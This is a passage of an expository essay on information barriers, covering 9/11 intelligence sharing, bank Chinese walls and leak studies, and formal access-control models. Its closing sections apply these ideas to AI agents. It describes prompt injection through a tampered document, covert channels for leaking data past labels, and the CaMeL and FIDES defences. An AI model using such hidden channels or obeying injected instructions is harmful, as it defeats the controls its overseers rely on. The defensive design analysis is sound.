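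On 11 June 2001, analysts from the FBI and the CIA met the New York agents who were investigating the bombing and showed them photographs of men in Kuala Lumpur. The agents asked why anyone had followed the men. The FBI analyst had read NSA reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility, but the reports carried a notice against passing them to criminal investigators without permission, so she did not mention them. The CIA analyst knew that Mihdhar had a US visa. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he later told investigators that he was not authorised to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Mihdhar received a new visa two days later and flew to New York on 4 July.

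In late August the FBI analyst learned that Mihdhar had entered the country, and she asked the New York office to find him. One of the Cole agents wanted to help, but she told him the wall excluded him because he worked on criminal cases, and she believed he had to destroy his copy of her request. He replied angrily that "someday someone will die". The Commission found that she had misunderstood the rules. The agent could have searched for Mihdhar as part of the existing Cole investigation, and the NSA had already approved giving him its information. The FBI instead assigned the search to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and marked it routine, which gave him 30 days to begin.

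The wall caused only some of these failures. The CIA's internal reports and its analyst's silence in June reflected the agency's own habits, and anyone could have marked the August request as urgent. Better sharing might not have prevented the attacks either. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* concludes that the FBI could have detained Mihdhar and his companion Nawaf al Hazmi if it had found them, but that finding them in time would have taken luck as well as skill.

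### Need to share, and the reply

The 9/11 Commission drew on such cases to object to need-to-know rules in general. Under these rules, whoever holds information has to predict who will need it, but the person who could use it may not know it exists and so may never ask. Agencies also punished people for sharing too much but never for sharing too little. The Commission wanted agencies to replace this culture with a "need to share". It proposed that they write reports that many people could read, keep the sources separate, and log every request for further details.

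In the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, Congress required more effective sharing of information about terrorism, as the Center for Public Integrity notes. But agencies kept the need-to-know rule. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) affirmed both the free flow of information within the government and the need to keep some of it secret.

Critics reply that wider sharing made later leaks larger. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables. The State Department had made them available on a military network as part of the post-2001 effort to share more, and it cut the connection once the leak became known. In the example with ten secrets, wider sharing would move an agency from separate groups of 100 back towards letting all 1,000 employees read everything.

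Manning's case supports this reply better than Snowden's or Teixeira's, because network administrators may have wide access even when agencies share little with each other. The Commission had also asked for controls on individual data and a record of who opened what, so a leak from a poorly monitored network does not refute its proposal. Such records may help an agency catch leakers early or identify them afterwards, but they cannot undo a leak.

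Separating information from its sources does not fully solve the problem of predicting who will need it either. Somebody still has to know enough about both sides of a barrier to notice that one side has what the other needs. In June 2001 the relevant facts were in the same room, but nobody there had the job of putting them together. Banks give a version of that job to supervisors who are allowed to see both sides of a Chinese wall.

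## Chinese walls in finance and how far they hold

Suppose a manufacturer warns its bank, which lends it money, that profits will fall far short of forecasts. The bank must keep the warning secret. Meanwhile, another department of the bank is advising a pension fund on whether to buy the manufacturer's shares, and the bank owes the fund careful advice. Passing on the warning would betray the manufacturer, but keeping quiet may expose the fund to a loss the bank could have prevented. The bank may also be tempted to sell its own shares in the manufacturer before anyone else hears the news.

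The law often treats a firm as knowing whatever its employees learn in their work, so a bank cannot easily escape liability by pointing out that its advisers knew nothing. If the bank has a Chinese wall, the law may instead judge each department by what its own staff knew.

Chinese walls provide the richest evidence on premise 2, that withheld information does not get through. Leaks are easier to detect in finance than in blind review, because a trader who learns a company's secret can make money from it in trades that regulators have on record, while a reviewer who learns an author's name may show no sign of it.

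Governments have sometimes split banks up instead of relying on walls. *Know Your Customer* (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, 2023, revised July 2026), a study of German banks, recounts this history. In 1933 the United States separated lending banks from investment banks, largely because of conflicts of interest, and it ended the separation in 1999. After the 2008 financial crisis, it banned banks with insured deposits from proprietary trading, or trading for their own profit. An expert group proposed a similar ban for the European Union in 2012, but the member states could not agree on one. European banks may therefore still lend to a company and trade its shares if they keep a wall between the two activities.

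### What the law asks of a wall

In the United States, Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires Chinese walls at firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. These firms must establish, maintain and enforce written policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of important nonpublic information. A firm can break this rule even if nobody misuses such information. *China Walls* (Lee, Nathan and Wang, 2024) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the act, routinely imposes large fines for inadequate walls.

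The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation forbids anyone to trade on inside information, but a Chinese wall can serve as a defence. Under Article 9, a bank whose lending staff hold such information may still trade the borrower's shares if it has adequate and effective arrangements to keep the information from the people who decide on the trades. The arrangements must also keep it from anyone who may have influenced the decision, which could include a manager who oversees both lending and trading.

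"Reasonably designed" and "adequate and effective" leave much room for argument. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, set a more demanding test in *Bolkiah v KPMG* (1999). KPMG, an accounting firm, had helped Prince Jefri Bolkiah, a brother of the Sultan of Brunei, with a large lawsuit and had learned a great deal about his finances. The Brunei Investment Agency, which the prince had once chaired, then hired KPMG to find out what had happened to some of its money. The prince's interests were likely to conflict with the agency's, so KPMG put a wall between the staff who had worked for him and the new team.

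Lord Millett, who gave the leading judgment, set out a two-stage test. A former client must first show that the firm holds their confidential information and that it may be relevant to work for someone with opposing interests. The firm must then show that there is no real risk that the information will reach the people doing that work. A risk counts as real if it is more than fanciful, even if it is not substantial.

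KPMG could not show this, and the court barred it from continuing the investigation. The firm had set up its wall specifically for that investigation, inside a single department whose staff moved between projects and were used to working together. Lord Millett thought that an effective wall would normally have to be an established part of a firm's structure. The test applies to former clients. A firm cannot act both for and against a current client without consent, even if it uses a wall.

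### The parts of a wall

Lord Millett listed the usual parts of a Chinese wall as physical separation, which can extend to where people eat; regular training; strict procedures and records for anyone who has to cross the wall; monitoring by compliance staff; and penalties for breaches. Lee and colleagues describe banks that now use separate entrances, soundproof and opaque partitions, and recordings of what walled-off staff say and write. Banks also have to limit which computer files each department can open. The Brewer–Nash model, which the next section explains, turned Chinese walls into access rules that a computer can enforce.

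A bank may also keep a restricted list of companies whose shares certain staff must not trade or recommend, usually because another department has secret information about them. The list can prevent misuse even after a leak, but it may also reveal information. If a bank lists companies only when it is advising on a takeover, a trader who sees a new name can infer that a takeover may be coming. Banks can make this inference less reliable by listing companies for several unrelated reasons. They can also keep a watch list that only compliance staff see, and use it to look for suspicious trades without alerting the traders.

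### How to infer a leak from trades

Researchers cannot listen to every conversation between a loan officer and a trader, so they look for trades that would be hard to explain unless the trader had inside information. They find an announcement that moved a company's share price and check whether the bank bought before good news or sold before bad news. They then compare the bank's record with what they would expect from a bank without inside information.

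One well-timed purchase proves little, because a trader who guesses will be right about half the time. Unusual success over thousands of announcements needs an explanation, but it may be an innocent one. A bank that lends mainly to carmakers may employ people who understand the car industry, so its traders may do well in carmakers' shares without private information from the lending side. Researchers therefore need comparisons in which the bank's expertise stays the same and only its access to private information changes.

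Haselmann and colleagues matched records of individual trades from BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, with the central bank's register of loans. No authority had previously linked these datasets for supervision. The researchers analysed about 168 million trades, worth €3.5 trillion, made around the time of 39,994 corporate events between 2012 and 2017. The sample covered 47 banks and 618 listed companies outside the financial sector.

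They counted a bank as having a lending relationship with a company if it was the company's largest lender or provided at least a quarter of its loans. For each event, they compared trades by banks with and without such a relationship. They also compared each bank's trades in its borrowers' shares with its trades in other companies from the same industry.

### German banks trading their borrowers' shares

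The main results cover unscheduled earnings or dividend news, such as a profit warning, that moved a share price by more than 2% relative to the market. In the two weeks before such news, a lending relationship made a bank 9.2 percentage points more likely to trade in the right direction. Random trading would be right 50% of the time.

Haselmann and colleagues also counted how often a bank traded in the right direction before the news and reversed its trades afterwards, as a trader would to take a quick profit. Random trading would produce this pattern 25% of the time. Banks without a lending relationship did so 25.8% of the time, and having a relationship raised the probability by 6.2 percentage points.

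A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of the leakage these figures imply. Suppose traders always choose the right direction when they have inside information and do so half the time when they don't. To raise their success rate from 50% to 59.2%, the information would have to reach them before about 18% of the events they trade on. The true leakage rate could be higher, because the lending side will not have known about every event in advance and informed traders can still make mistakes. A wall that leaked this often might still stop most inside information, but it would fall far short of the test in *Bolkiah*.

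The trades were also profitable, and each lending relationship added roughly €400,000 to a bank's trading profits per quarter. A comparison of the same bank's profits from the same company's shares during and outside the relationship gave a higher but statistically less certain estimate of about €800,000. On average, the banks made no profit from trading other companies' shares.

Expertise does not explain these results well. It should help most before scheduled announcements, which analysts can prepare for, but the banks' advantage was much larger before unscheduled ones. This advantage was also present when unscheduled news surprised the market, but not when the share price moved by less than 2%.

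The timing of the loans is further evidence against expertise as the explanation. Haselmann and colleagues found that the same bank traded the same company's shares unusually well only while it was a major lender to that company, whereas expertise would build gradually and outlast the loans. The bank's advantage was about three times as large in the quarter after a new loan, when it would recently have asked for up-to-date financial information.

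The researchers also examined events that involved both a borrower and a company with which the bank had no lending relationship, such as the borrower's planned takeover of that company. Before these joint events, the borrower's bank was about 20 percentage points more likely to trade the other company's shares in the right direction and then reverse the trade. It had no such advantage before other news about the same company. The exact figure is uncertain because there were relatively few joint events to study, but expertise seems unlikely to explain an advantage before a company's merger and not before its profit warning.

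These tests are strong evidence that private information reached the traders, but they cannot show exactly how. For instance, a borrower's executives might have spoken directly to the bank's traders, in which case the information would have bypassed both the lending department and the wall.

### Accident or design

Some leaks may be careless. Haselmann and colleagues cite a 2012 SEC report on staff meetings attended by people from both sides of the wall. But the way banks executed their trades suggests at least some traders knew they had something to hide.

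Banks tended to build their well-timed positions in borrowers' shares through many small trades instead of a few large ones. They began doing this when the lending relationship started and stopped when it ended. They showed no advantage before news that moved a share price by more than 10%, even though inside information would be most valuable then. Almost all the insider-trading prosecutions that BaFin disclosed in its annual reports for 2012 to 2017 involved price movements above 10%, so a cautious trader would have had good reason to avoid trading before such news.

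This evidence is suggestive at best. A trader might split a large order into small ones only to limit its effect on the price. Events above 10% are also rarer, so an advantage there would be harder to detect.

Other traders seem to have suspected that the banks knew more about their borrowers than they did, and to have charged the banks extra for that risk. Traders know who is on the other side of a direct deal between two parties, but not of a deal on an exchange. Haselmann and colleagues found that banks received worse prices for their borrowers' shares in direct deals than on exchanges. The difference was about 22–23% of the usual gap between buying and selling prices.

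### The supervisor above the wall

A Chinese wall makes it harder to manage risk across the whole bank. If the lending department and the trading desk each take on large risks connected with the same company, the bank could suffer a loss that neither department could have predicted. International banking standards and German rules therefore require a central risk-management department to collect information from the entire bank. This department sits above the wall, so it is allowed to see what both sides know.

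Suppose the trading desk has bet heavily that a borrower's shares will fall, and the lending department learns that somebody is about to buy the company at a high price. The risk manager can see that the bank is about to lose a lot of money. Her job is to limit the bank's losses, but she must not tell the traders about the takeover. If she lowers the desk's limit on bets against the company, the traders may well guess that good news is coming.

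In that case nobody has disclosed the secret. The traders have worked out the reason for a legitimate instruction, so this would be a failure of premise 3, which concerns inference, more than of premise 2. Routine use of lending information could have a similar effect. Haselmann and colleagues explain that the lending side's estimates of how likely a borrower is to default help set the limits traders must follow.

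The researchers had no data on the limits themselves, so they looked at how banks changed their existing positions, using the holdings records available for 33 of the 47 banks. Before good news about a borrower, banks that had bet against its shares bought large numbers of them, reducing or closing the bet. Before bad news, banks that owned the shares sold them. Both effects were, if anything, stronger when the original position was large, which is also when a risk manager would be most likely to intervene.

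Risk management cannot explain all the trading, however. Before good news, banks that already owned a borrower's shares bought more, and banks with no position also bought, but less. A risk manager trying to prevent losses would have no reason to encourage either group to buy. Risk management better explains the trading before bad news, because the banks sold shares they owned but did not start betting against their borrowers.

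Any organisation that needs both separation and oversight could have the same problem. A supervisor who sees both sides of the wall can make the kind of connection that FBI and CIA staff missed in June 2001, but her instructions may then reveal what the wall was meant to hide. A later section considers AI coordinators that see every role's context.

### Merger advisers and affiliated funds

Earlier studies looked for leaks in other parts of finance, usually with less detailed data, and Haselmann and colleagues summarise several that found them. Massa and Rehman (2008) reported that mutual funds traded profitably in companies that borrowed from banks in the same financial group. Jegadeesh and Tang (2010) found that institutions advising takeover targets traded profitably before the takeovers. Ivashina and Sun (2011) studied investors who had joined in lending to a company and so received private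 information about it. These investors earned unusually high returns around major changes to the loan.

In *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*, Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012) found little evidence that when investment banks advised on takeovers and other transactions, their clients and market makers traded on the information beforehand. (Market makers stand ready to buy and sell a security so that other people can trade it easily.) They used records of individual trades, and argued that their results cast doubt on earlier studies, which mostly relied on quarterly reports of what investors owned. A quarterly report can show that a fund owned more of a company's shares at the end of March than at the end of December, but not whether it bought them before or after an announcement in February.

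The two studies examined different recipients of information, which could explain why they disagree. An adviser's clients might learn nothing about a takeover even if a lender's own trading desk regularly learned about its borrowers. Better data alone cannot explain the disagreement, because the German study by Haselmann and colleagues also used individual trades and did find leaks. That study grouped market making with proprietary trading because the two are hard to tell apart, but its results were similar without market making.

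### Currency dealers and their sister funds

The strongest evidence that Chinese walls can work comes from the market for Israeli shekels. Lee and colleagues studied banking groups that own both currency dealers, which trade with customers, and investment funds. A wall separates each dealer from the funds in its group, but not the funds from one another. The study covered almost every shekel trade between January 2019 and March 2024, about 20 million.

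The researchers began with days on which a dealer made an exceptionally large trade, because a firm that trades so heavily probably has valuable information. They then checked whether a fund in the dealer's group also traded more than usual. Public news might lead many firms to trade more on such a day, so they compared the fund with unrelated funds that never traded with the dealer. If information had crossed the wall, trading by the fund in the dealer's group should have risen more than trading by the unrelated funds.

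The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the sister funds' trading and the unrelated funds' trading before, on or after the day of the large trade. But when funds in the same group had no wall between them and one made an exceptionally large trade, the others' trading rose by at least 1.80 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much a firm's daily trading volume normally varies. These groups were evidently willing to share information internally when no wall prevented it.

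Lee and colleagues also checked that their method could detect information sharing between a dealer and a fund. Dealers are known to pass it to regular customers, and those customers' trading rose by 0.76 standard deviations when the dealer made a large trade. They excluded customers that had traded with the dealer on or after the day of the large trade, so that trade could not have produced the increase.

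The estimate for leaks from dealers to sister funds rules out only increases larger than 0.53 standard deviations, so the study might have missed a leak about two-thirds as strong as the sharing with regular customers. For information travelling from funds to sister dealers, the study rules out anything above 0.082.

The result for funds without walls also has a weakness, since two funds in one group might trade heavily on the same day because they subscribe to the same research, not because they communicated. The increase was 1.80 standard deviations when the two funds used different dealers and 3.15 when they shared dealers, so a shared source can make firms look as though they are communicating. Premise 4 raises the same problem for AI roles.

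### Why the German and shekel results differ

It would be a mistake to treat one study as having refuted the other, because they differ in almost every respect that matters.

| | German shares | Israeli shekels |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2012–2017 | 2019–2024 |
| The wall separates | A bank's lending side from its own traders | A dealer from funds in the same group |
| Valuable information | News about a borrower, perhaps weeks in advance | Whatever lies behind a large trade, useful for a few days |
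| Main enforcement | German regulators under EU rules | Foreign regulators, especially the SEC |
| Sign of a leak | Well-timed purchases and sales in the two weeks before news | More trading around the day of a large trade |

Lee and colleagues suggest that the period may explain the difference. Between 2012 and 2017, US regulators were still putting into effect the stricter rules introduced after the 2008 crisis. Rules that arrived gradually should have made leaks rarer over time, but Haselmann and colleagues found similar results before and after Germany's banking reform, with which banks had to comply by July 2016. That reform is only a weak test of whether stricter rules would have helped, because it moved some large trading operations into separate subsidiaries and did little to strengthen walls.

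Enforcement may matter more than the date. All the banking groups in the shekel study were active in the United States, where the SEC can fine a firm for an inadequate wall without proving that anyone misused information. A German trader who avoided the most dramatic announcements seems to have run little risk of prosecution. Israel did not require or enforce these walls. This helps the study, because the groups had no reason to hide suspicious trades from the Israeli authorities that collected the data.

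The two methods also detect different kinds of leak. The shekel study measures a fund's total trading, counting purchases and sales alike, so it would miss a fund that received a tip and bought dollars instead of selling them but traded the same amount. It might also miss a fund that spread its trades over several weeks, as the German banks appear to have done with their small orders. Lee and colleagues reasonably answer the second point by arguing that information in currency markets loses its value within days.

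Finally, the walls were different. The German traders were using the bank's own money, so risk managers had to set their limits with the bank's loans in mind. Funds usually invest other people's money, so a banking group has less reason to coordinate their positions with those of its dealers. If much of the information travels through instructions from above the wall, more of it would probably reach a bank's trading desk than a sister fund.

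Both studies' findings are probably correct for the walls they examined. They suggest that a wall can hold between two units that would otherwise share much information, and that a wall required by law can still leak for years. They cannot separate the effect of enforcement from that of the central risk managers, because both changed at once. Repeating the German analysis on later trades would at least separate the effect of the period from the other causes.

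### A wall that customers could not check

All these studies assume that the firms had walls. In September 2023 the SEC sued Virtu Financial, a large trading firm, and its subsidiary Virtu Americas, alleging that the wall the firm described to its customers largely did not exist. According to Reuters, the SEC said that the subsidiary handled about a quarter of the market orders placed by individual American investors during the period in question. It also said that Virtu repeatedly assured customers that it protected their information with "information barriers" and "systemic separation between business groups".

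The SEC alleged that virtually all of the subsidiary's employees could look up customers' trades, including the customers' names, the securities, the prices and the amounts (Bloomberg Law, *Virtu to Pay $2.5 Million in SEC's Client Trade Data Case*, 2025). Staff allegedly shared a generic username and password for the database containing this information. A shared login also makes a leak harder to trace, because access records don't identify who opened a file.

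Virtu's customers had no practical way to discover any of this, because an effective wall looks the same from outside as one that exists only on paper. Users of an AI system are in a similar position when its developer says that the critic cannot see the planner's working. Before relying on that claim, they would need to know what the critic's context contained and which files it could open.

The case could have clarified how strong a wall Section 15(g) requires, but the two sides settled before the court could decide. At a hearing in August 2024, lawyers for both sides agreed that no earlier court decision had answered the question, according to the National Law Review. The SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025) records that a federal court in New York entered the final judgment on 2 December 2025, and that Virtu Americas neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The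 subsidiary agreed to pay $2.5 million and accepted a permanent order not to violate Section 15(g), while the SEC dropped its fraud claims.

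## Formal rules for who may read and write what

Virtu promised its customers "systemic separation", and US law required its policies to be "reasonably designed". A computer cannot enforce either standard, and nobody can prove that a firm has met it. Computer scientists have therefore written stricter definitions, under which a barrier holds only if no permitted sequence of reads and writes can carry information across it. With these definitions, premise 2, that withheld information does not get through, can be proved or refuted for a given set of rules. The definitions also show how a secret can cross a barrier without anyone opening a forbidden file.

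### No reading up, no writing down

An object is anything that holds information, such as a file. A subject is a running program that reads or writes objects, usually on a person's behalf. An object's label records how secret the object is, and a subject's label records the highest level of secrecy the subject may read.

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) describes a computer whose users have different clearances but share one store of data. In this model, a label has two parts: a classification, such as confidential or secret, and a set of need-to-know categories, such as project names. One label dominates another if its classification is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. For example, a submarine engineer's label of (secret, {submarines}) dominates (confidential, {submarines}), but not (top secret, {submarines}) or (confidential, {spies}).

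Landwehr, in a survey of security models for the US Naval Research Laboratory, sums up the Bell–LaPadula model as "no read up" and "no write down". In terms of labels, the two rules are:

1. A subject may read an object only if the subject's label dominates the object's.
2. A subject may write to an object only if the object's label dominates the subject's.

The read rule keeps every secret file from anyone without the right label, but the write rule is also needed to stop programs from copying secrets into unclassified files. The engineer reads files through programs that run with her permissions, and she may not know everything those programs do. Suppose her text editor contains a Trojan horse, hidden code that leaks data while the program does its advertised job. Without the write rule, the editor could copy a secret submarine design into an unclassified file, which the read rule would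 let anybody read.

ADEPT-50, a system from the late 1960s that ran at several sites in the Pentagon, lacked this protection. It refused to open files above a user's level. But, as Landwehr explains, a Trojan horse could still copy classified information into an existing unclassified file.

### A rule that depends on past reading

Classifications do not suit a firm of consultants, because one client's file is no more secret than another's. Young's lecture slides, *The Chinese Wall Policy*, give the example of a lawyer who advises American Airlines. Advising United Airlines as well could betray a confidence, but advising McDonald's would not. The lawyer could have chosen either airline at first, but choosing one ruled out the other.

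In 1989 Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, turned this idea into rules for a computer. They put all the files about one company into a company dataset, and the datasets of competing companies into a conflict-of-interest class. Banks might form one class and oil companies another. The computer keeps a record of which files each person has opened, and applies this read rule:

- A subject may read a file if it belongs to a company whose files she has already read, or to a conflict class from which she has read nothing.

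A new analyst can therefore open any company's file, but once she has read Oil A's she can never open Oil B's. This means a firm with five carmakers as clients needs at least five analysts. Even five may be too few, because if they all choose to read Oil A's file as well, none of them can open Oil B's.

The read rule alone cannot keep competitors' secrets apart. Suppose two analysts both work on Bank A, but analyst 1 also works on Oil A and analyst 2 also works on Oil B.

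1. Analyst 1 reads in Oil A's file that the company is about to issue a profit warning.
2. She adds this to Bank A's file, perhaps in a note about the bank's loans. A Trojan horse in her software could do the same without her knowledge.
3. Analyst 2, who has already read Oil B's file, opens Bank A's file and finds the warning.

Each analyst has opened the files of one bank and one oil company, so neither has broken the read rule. But analyst 2 now has private information about two competitors. Brewer and Nash therefore added a write rule:

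- A subject may write to a file only if the read rule lets her open it and she cannot read unsanitised information about any other company.

Analyst 1 can read Oil A's file, so this rule stops her from writing to Bank A's, and the leak fails at the second step.

Sanitised information is company data disguised so that readers cannot tell which company it describes. Everyone may read it, and reading it does not restrict what a subject may write. Brewer and Nash assumed that firms could disguise data well enough to hide the company's identity.

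### Letting analysts write again

Sandhu (1992) pointed out in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* that, under the write rule, an analyst who has read two companies' files can no longer write to any file. An analyst who has read only one company's files can write only to those. At a firm that followed the rule, experienced analysts would soon be able to read about their clients but not record their conclusions.

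Sandhu blames this on treating a person and her programs as the same subject. No rule inside a computer can stop a dishonest analyst from leaking secrets, because she can telephone a newspaper. The write rule can only protect an honest analyst from software that leaks without her knowledge, so it needs to restrict each program, not everything she does in her career.

In his version, the analyst decides when she logs in which clients she will work on. Every program she starts in that session gets a fixed label with one slot for each conflict class. The label [Bank A, –], for instance, covers Bank A and no oil company. In the strictest form of the scheme, programs may write only to files that carry exactly their own label. Analyst 1 can then choose among four kinds of session:

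| Label of the session | Her programs may read | Her programs may write |
|---|---|---|
| [–, –] | Public files | Public files |
| [Bank A, –] | Public files, Bank A's files | Bank A's files |
| [–, Oil A] | Public files, Oil A's files | Oil A's files |
| [Bank A, Oil A] | All of these, and joint reports on both companies | Joint reports |

A Trojan horse in a Bank A session cannot open Oil A's file, so it cannot copy the profit warning in it. The analyst can still write about both companies, but only in joint reports that carry both names.

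Analyst 2 cannot open those reports. The system keeps a label for each person as well as for each session. A person's label rises as he reads more and never falls. Analyst 2's label is [Bank A, Oil B], so reading a joint report would put two competitors in the same slot.

The labels form a lattice, so any two of them have a lowest label that dominates both. For [Bank A, –] and [–, Oil A] that label is [Bank A, Oil A], and for [–, Oil A] and [–, Oil B] it is the label at the top of the lattice, which the system never gives to any program. Brewer and Nash had argued that the Bell–LaPadula model could not fully express their policy because it did not record what each person had already read. In Sandhu's version, each person's label records this history by rising, while their programs follow the two Bell–LaPadula rules.

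Analyst 1 might remember the profit warning and type it into Bank A's file the next day. Sandhu accepts this and relies on her honesty. His scheme suits language models better than people in this respect, because a designer could use separate runs for Bank A and Oil A, and the warning would not pass between them unless stored memory or a shared file connected them.

### The 2024 machine-checked version

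The original write rule leaves some questions open. In *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised*, Capozucca, Cristiá and colleagues (2024) could not agree on whether permission to write to a file should include permission to read it. They found both versions safe and included both in a more precise statement of the rules.

They also pointed out that, as a consequence, subjects can lose permissions they already have. Suppose analyst 1 has opened Bank A's file for reading and writing, and then asks to read Oil A's. The system must either refuse or withdraw her permission to write to Bank A's file. If it checked the write rule only when it first gave her that permission, she could read about the profit warning in Oil A's file and copy it into Bank A's. When the researchers modelled a read rule that left old write permissions in place, their software detected the violation.

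Brewer and Nash claimed that their rules confine unsanitised information to its own company's dataset, but they did not define information flow. Capozucca and colleagues supplied a definition, under which information can flow from one file to another if a subject reads the first and later writes to the second, or if a chain of such steps connects them.

They proved the claim in two stages. First, they used a program called {log} to confirm that no permitted step could break this condition: if a subject may write to a file, all the unsanitised files it has read belong to the same company as that file. Then they used Coq, software that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that the condition prevents leaks through chains of any length.

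A proof of this kind gives stronger assurance than the trading studies, which can find evidence of a leak but cannot show that leaks are impossible. However, the proof applies only to the rules as written. A bank's software may implement them incorrectly, and its employees may share restricted information in conversation.

The rules also simplify conflicts of interest by sorting companies into classes. In the year Brewer and Nash published, T. Y. Lin objected that conflicts do not always fall into neat classes. Capozucca and colleagues illustrate his point with two readers who each have a conflict of interest with an author but none with each other, so putting all three in one class would wrongly treat the readers as conflicting. Their proof keeps the original classes, and they describe extending it to Lin's more general version as a priority.

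### Signals that are not files

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. The program could leak the data through stored files or by encoding it in a legitimate output, such as the amount billed. It could also use what Lampson called covert channels, features of a system that nobody intended for communication.

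Many systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. Lampson showed how two programs can use this precaution to send a signal, and the method would work despite the labels in the table above. Suppose a malicious program in analyst 1's joint session has information about Oil A's profit warning and may read Bank A's file, while another in analyst 2's Bank A session may write to that file. At agreed moments, the first program either opens the file or leaves it alone. The second tries to write to it, recording a 1 if it gets an error and a 0 if it succeeds.

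By repeating this, the programs can send the whole profit warning without breaking the read rule or the write rule. As a remedy, Lampson suggested that when someone wants to write to a file that a confined program is reading, the system can give the confined program its own copy, so that the writer sees no error.

Other signals are harder to remove. A program can slow the whole computer by making heavy demands on it, and another program can detect the delay. Multicians, a website about the early operating system Multics, describes such a channel that relied on page faults, which occur when a program needs data that is not in main memory. The channel carried short messages about as fast as electronic mail. To close a similar channel that used demand for the processor, the system would have had to reserve processor time for work at higher levels of secrecy and leave that time unused when the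 work did not need it.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed a definition of security that covers such signals in principle. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. Let w be any sequence of commands that users give to the system, and let P(w) be the same sequence without the first group's commands. Then, for every w and every user u in the second group:

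output to u after w = output to u after P(w)

This condition is called noninterference. The file trick violates it, because removing the first program's commands would also remove the second program's errors. Noninterference can require a system to mislead people. If a user must not learn that another group has created a file, the system has to keep reporting that the file does not exist.

A proof of noninterference covers only the outputs that the designer included in the model. Landwehr observes that models of this general type treat each step as instantaneous, which tends to hide signals that depend on timing. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

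A confined program that kept no memory and never called another program could not leak anything, but Lampson considered total isolation impractical. He suggested limiting how much information covert channels can carry, which takes fewer resources than blocking every channel.

### A planner, a critic and a shared notes file

AI roles that share a file can have the same problem as the two analysts. Suppose the hospital wants its critic to judge the migration plan without seeing the planner's working, but both roles can read and write a notes file that lists servers and deadlines. The planner's working corresponds to Oil A's file and the notes to Bank A's.

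1. The planner decides in its working to reject the safer method because it would take three weeks longer.
2. It adds a line to the notes saying that the safer method is too slow.
3. The critic reads the notes before it judges the plan.

The critic has not opened the working, but it now knows the planner's reason and may be less likely to question the decision. The Bell–LaPadula rules are enough to describe this case, because the critic holds no rival secret that would create a conflict of interest. If the working has a higher label than the notes, the write rule blocks the second step.

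The write rule would also stop the planner from delivering its plan. The planner has read its own working and the critic must be able to read the plan, so delivering the plan counts as writing down. Starting a new session, as Sandhu proposed for analysts, solves only part of the problem. A separate run that has never seen the working can maintain the list of servers, but it cannot deliver a plan that exists only in the planner's context. The hospital therefore has to make an exception for the plan.

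Complete noninterference would be too strict for the same reason, since the critic could not see anything the planner had done. The hospital needs a weaker condition, under which the working can affect what the critic sees only through the ten steps. Goguen and Meseguer's approach allows this because it doesn't assume that if one role may influence a second, and the second may influence a third, then the first may also influence the third.

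A designer can test the weaker condition by changing the working, keeping the ten steps the same, and checking that nothing in the critic's context changes. Comparing the critic's inputs is better than comparing its verdicts, because a language model may give different answers to identical inputs.

Such a test covers only the channels the designer thought to examine. Landwehr describes the ideal enforcement mechanism as a small part of the system that checks every access, works correctly and resists tampering. If AI roles can reach a message board or a temporary folder that this mechanism does not control, the labels on their files offer little protection.

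### Labels for AI agents

Two systems presented in 2025, CaMeL (from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich) and FIDES (from Microsoft), apply labels to AI agents. Both mainly address prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something a model will read, such as an email that tells an assistant to forward private files. The attack resembles a Trojan horse because the agent has the user's permissions but the attacker influences how it uses them.

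Such systems need labels for integrity as well as confidentiality. A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records whether somebody untrusted could have influenced it. Landwehr credits Biba with adding integrity to the Bell–LaPadula model to deal with unauthorised changes to data.

Suppose a hospital manager asks an assistant built on CaMeL to send the migration schedule to the contractor named in last week's minutes. The system works as follows:

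1. One model sees the request but not the minutes. It writes a short program that opens the minutes, finds the contractor's address and sends the schedule there.
2. A second model reads the minutes and returns the address. It has no tools, so it cannot send anything itself.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record, for each piece of data, of where it came from and who may read it.
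4. Before the email goes out, the software checks these records against the hospital's policy, which might allow schedules to go only to approved contractors.

An attacker who has tampered with the minutes cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never reads the minutes. He might still trick the second model into returning his own address, and then the policy has to stop the email.

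FIDES lets the planning model see results and change its plan as it goes. Each result carries labels, and the model's context takes on the labels of everything it reads. To prevent one suspicious email from affecting the rest of the task, the system can store the email under a name and hide its contents from the planner, which can still pass the email to a tool. If the planner needs to know something about the email, a separate model can read it and answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. Ordinary software checks the labels before any action with serious consequences.

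These systems can guarantee that nothing a model reads will make it take an action the policy forbids. The guarantee depends on correct labels, a suitable policy and working software, but not on the model's judgement. It therefore holds even when an attacker has completely fooled the model, a case in which a written instruction to ignore suspicious commands may fail. The systems do not guarantee that the permitted actions are sensible. Some covert channels remain, since an outsider might learn something from how long a task takes or how many requests it makes.

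The hospital could use similar labels to keep the planner's working out of the critic's context. Covert channels would probably matter less than in Lampson's problem, because the hospital is trying to prevent undue influence and has no reason to think the planner is sending coded messages. If it feared that an attacker had taken over the planner to steal patients' records, it would have to take these channels much more seriously.

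### Why a summary needs a trusted release

In ordinary software, a programmer can often trace an output to particular inputs. If a line of code adds two numbers, the result depends only on those two numbers. A language model produces each word from its whole context, and nobody can reliably tell from the text which parts of the context affected that word.

Suppose one run of a model reads both the planner's working and a list of servers, then recommends copying the records at night. The recommendation may come from the list, the working or both. The model might also leave out a warning because the planner had already dismissed it in the working, and the text would not show the omission. The only safe policy is to give the output a label that dominates the labels of everything the model read.

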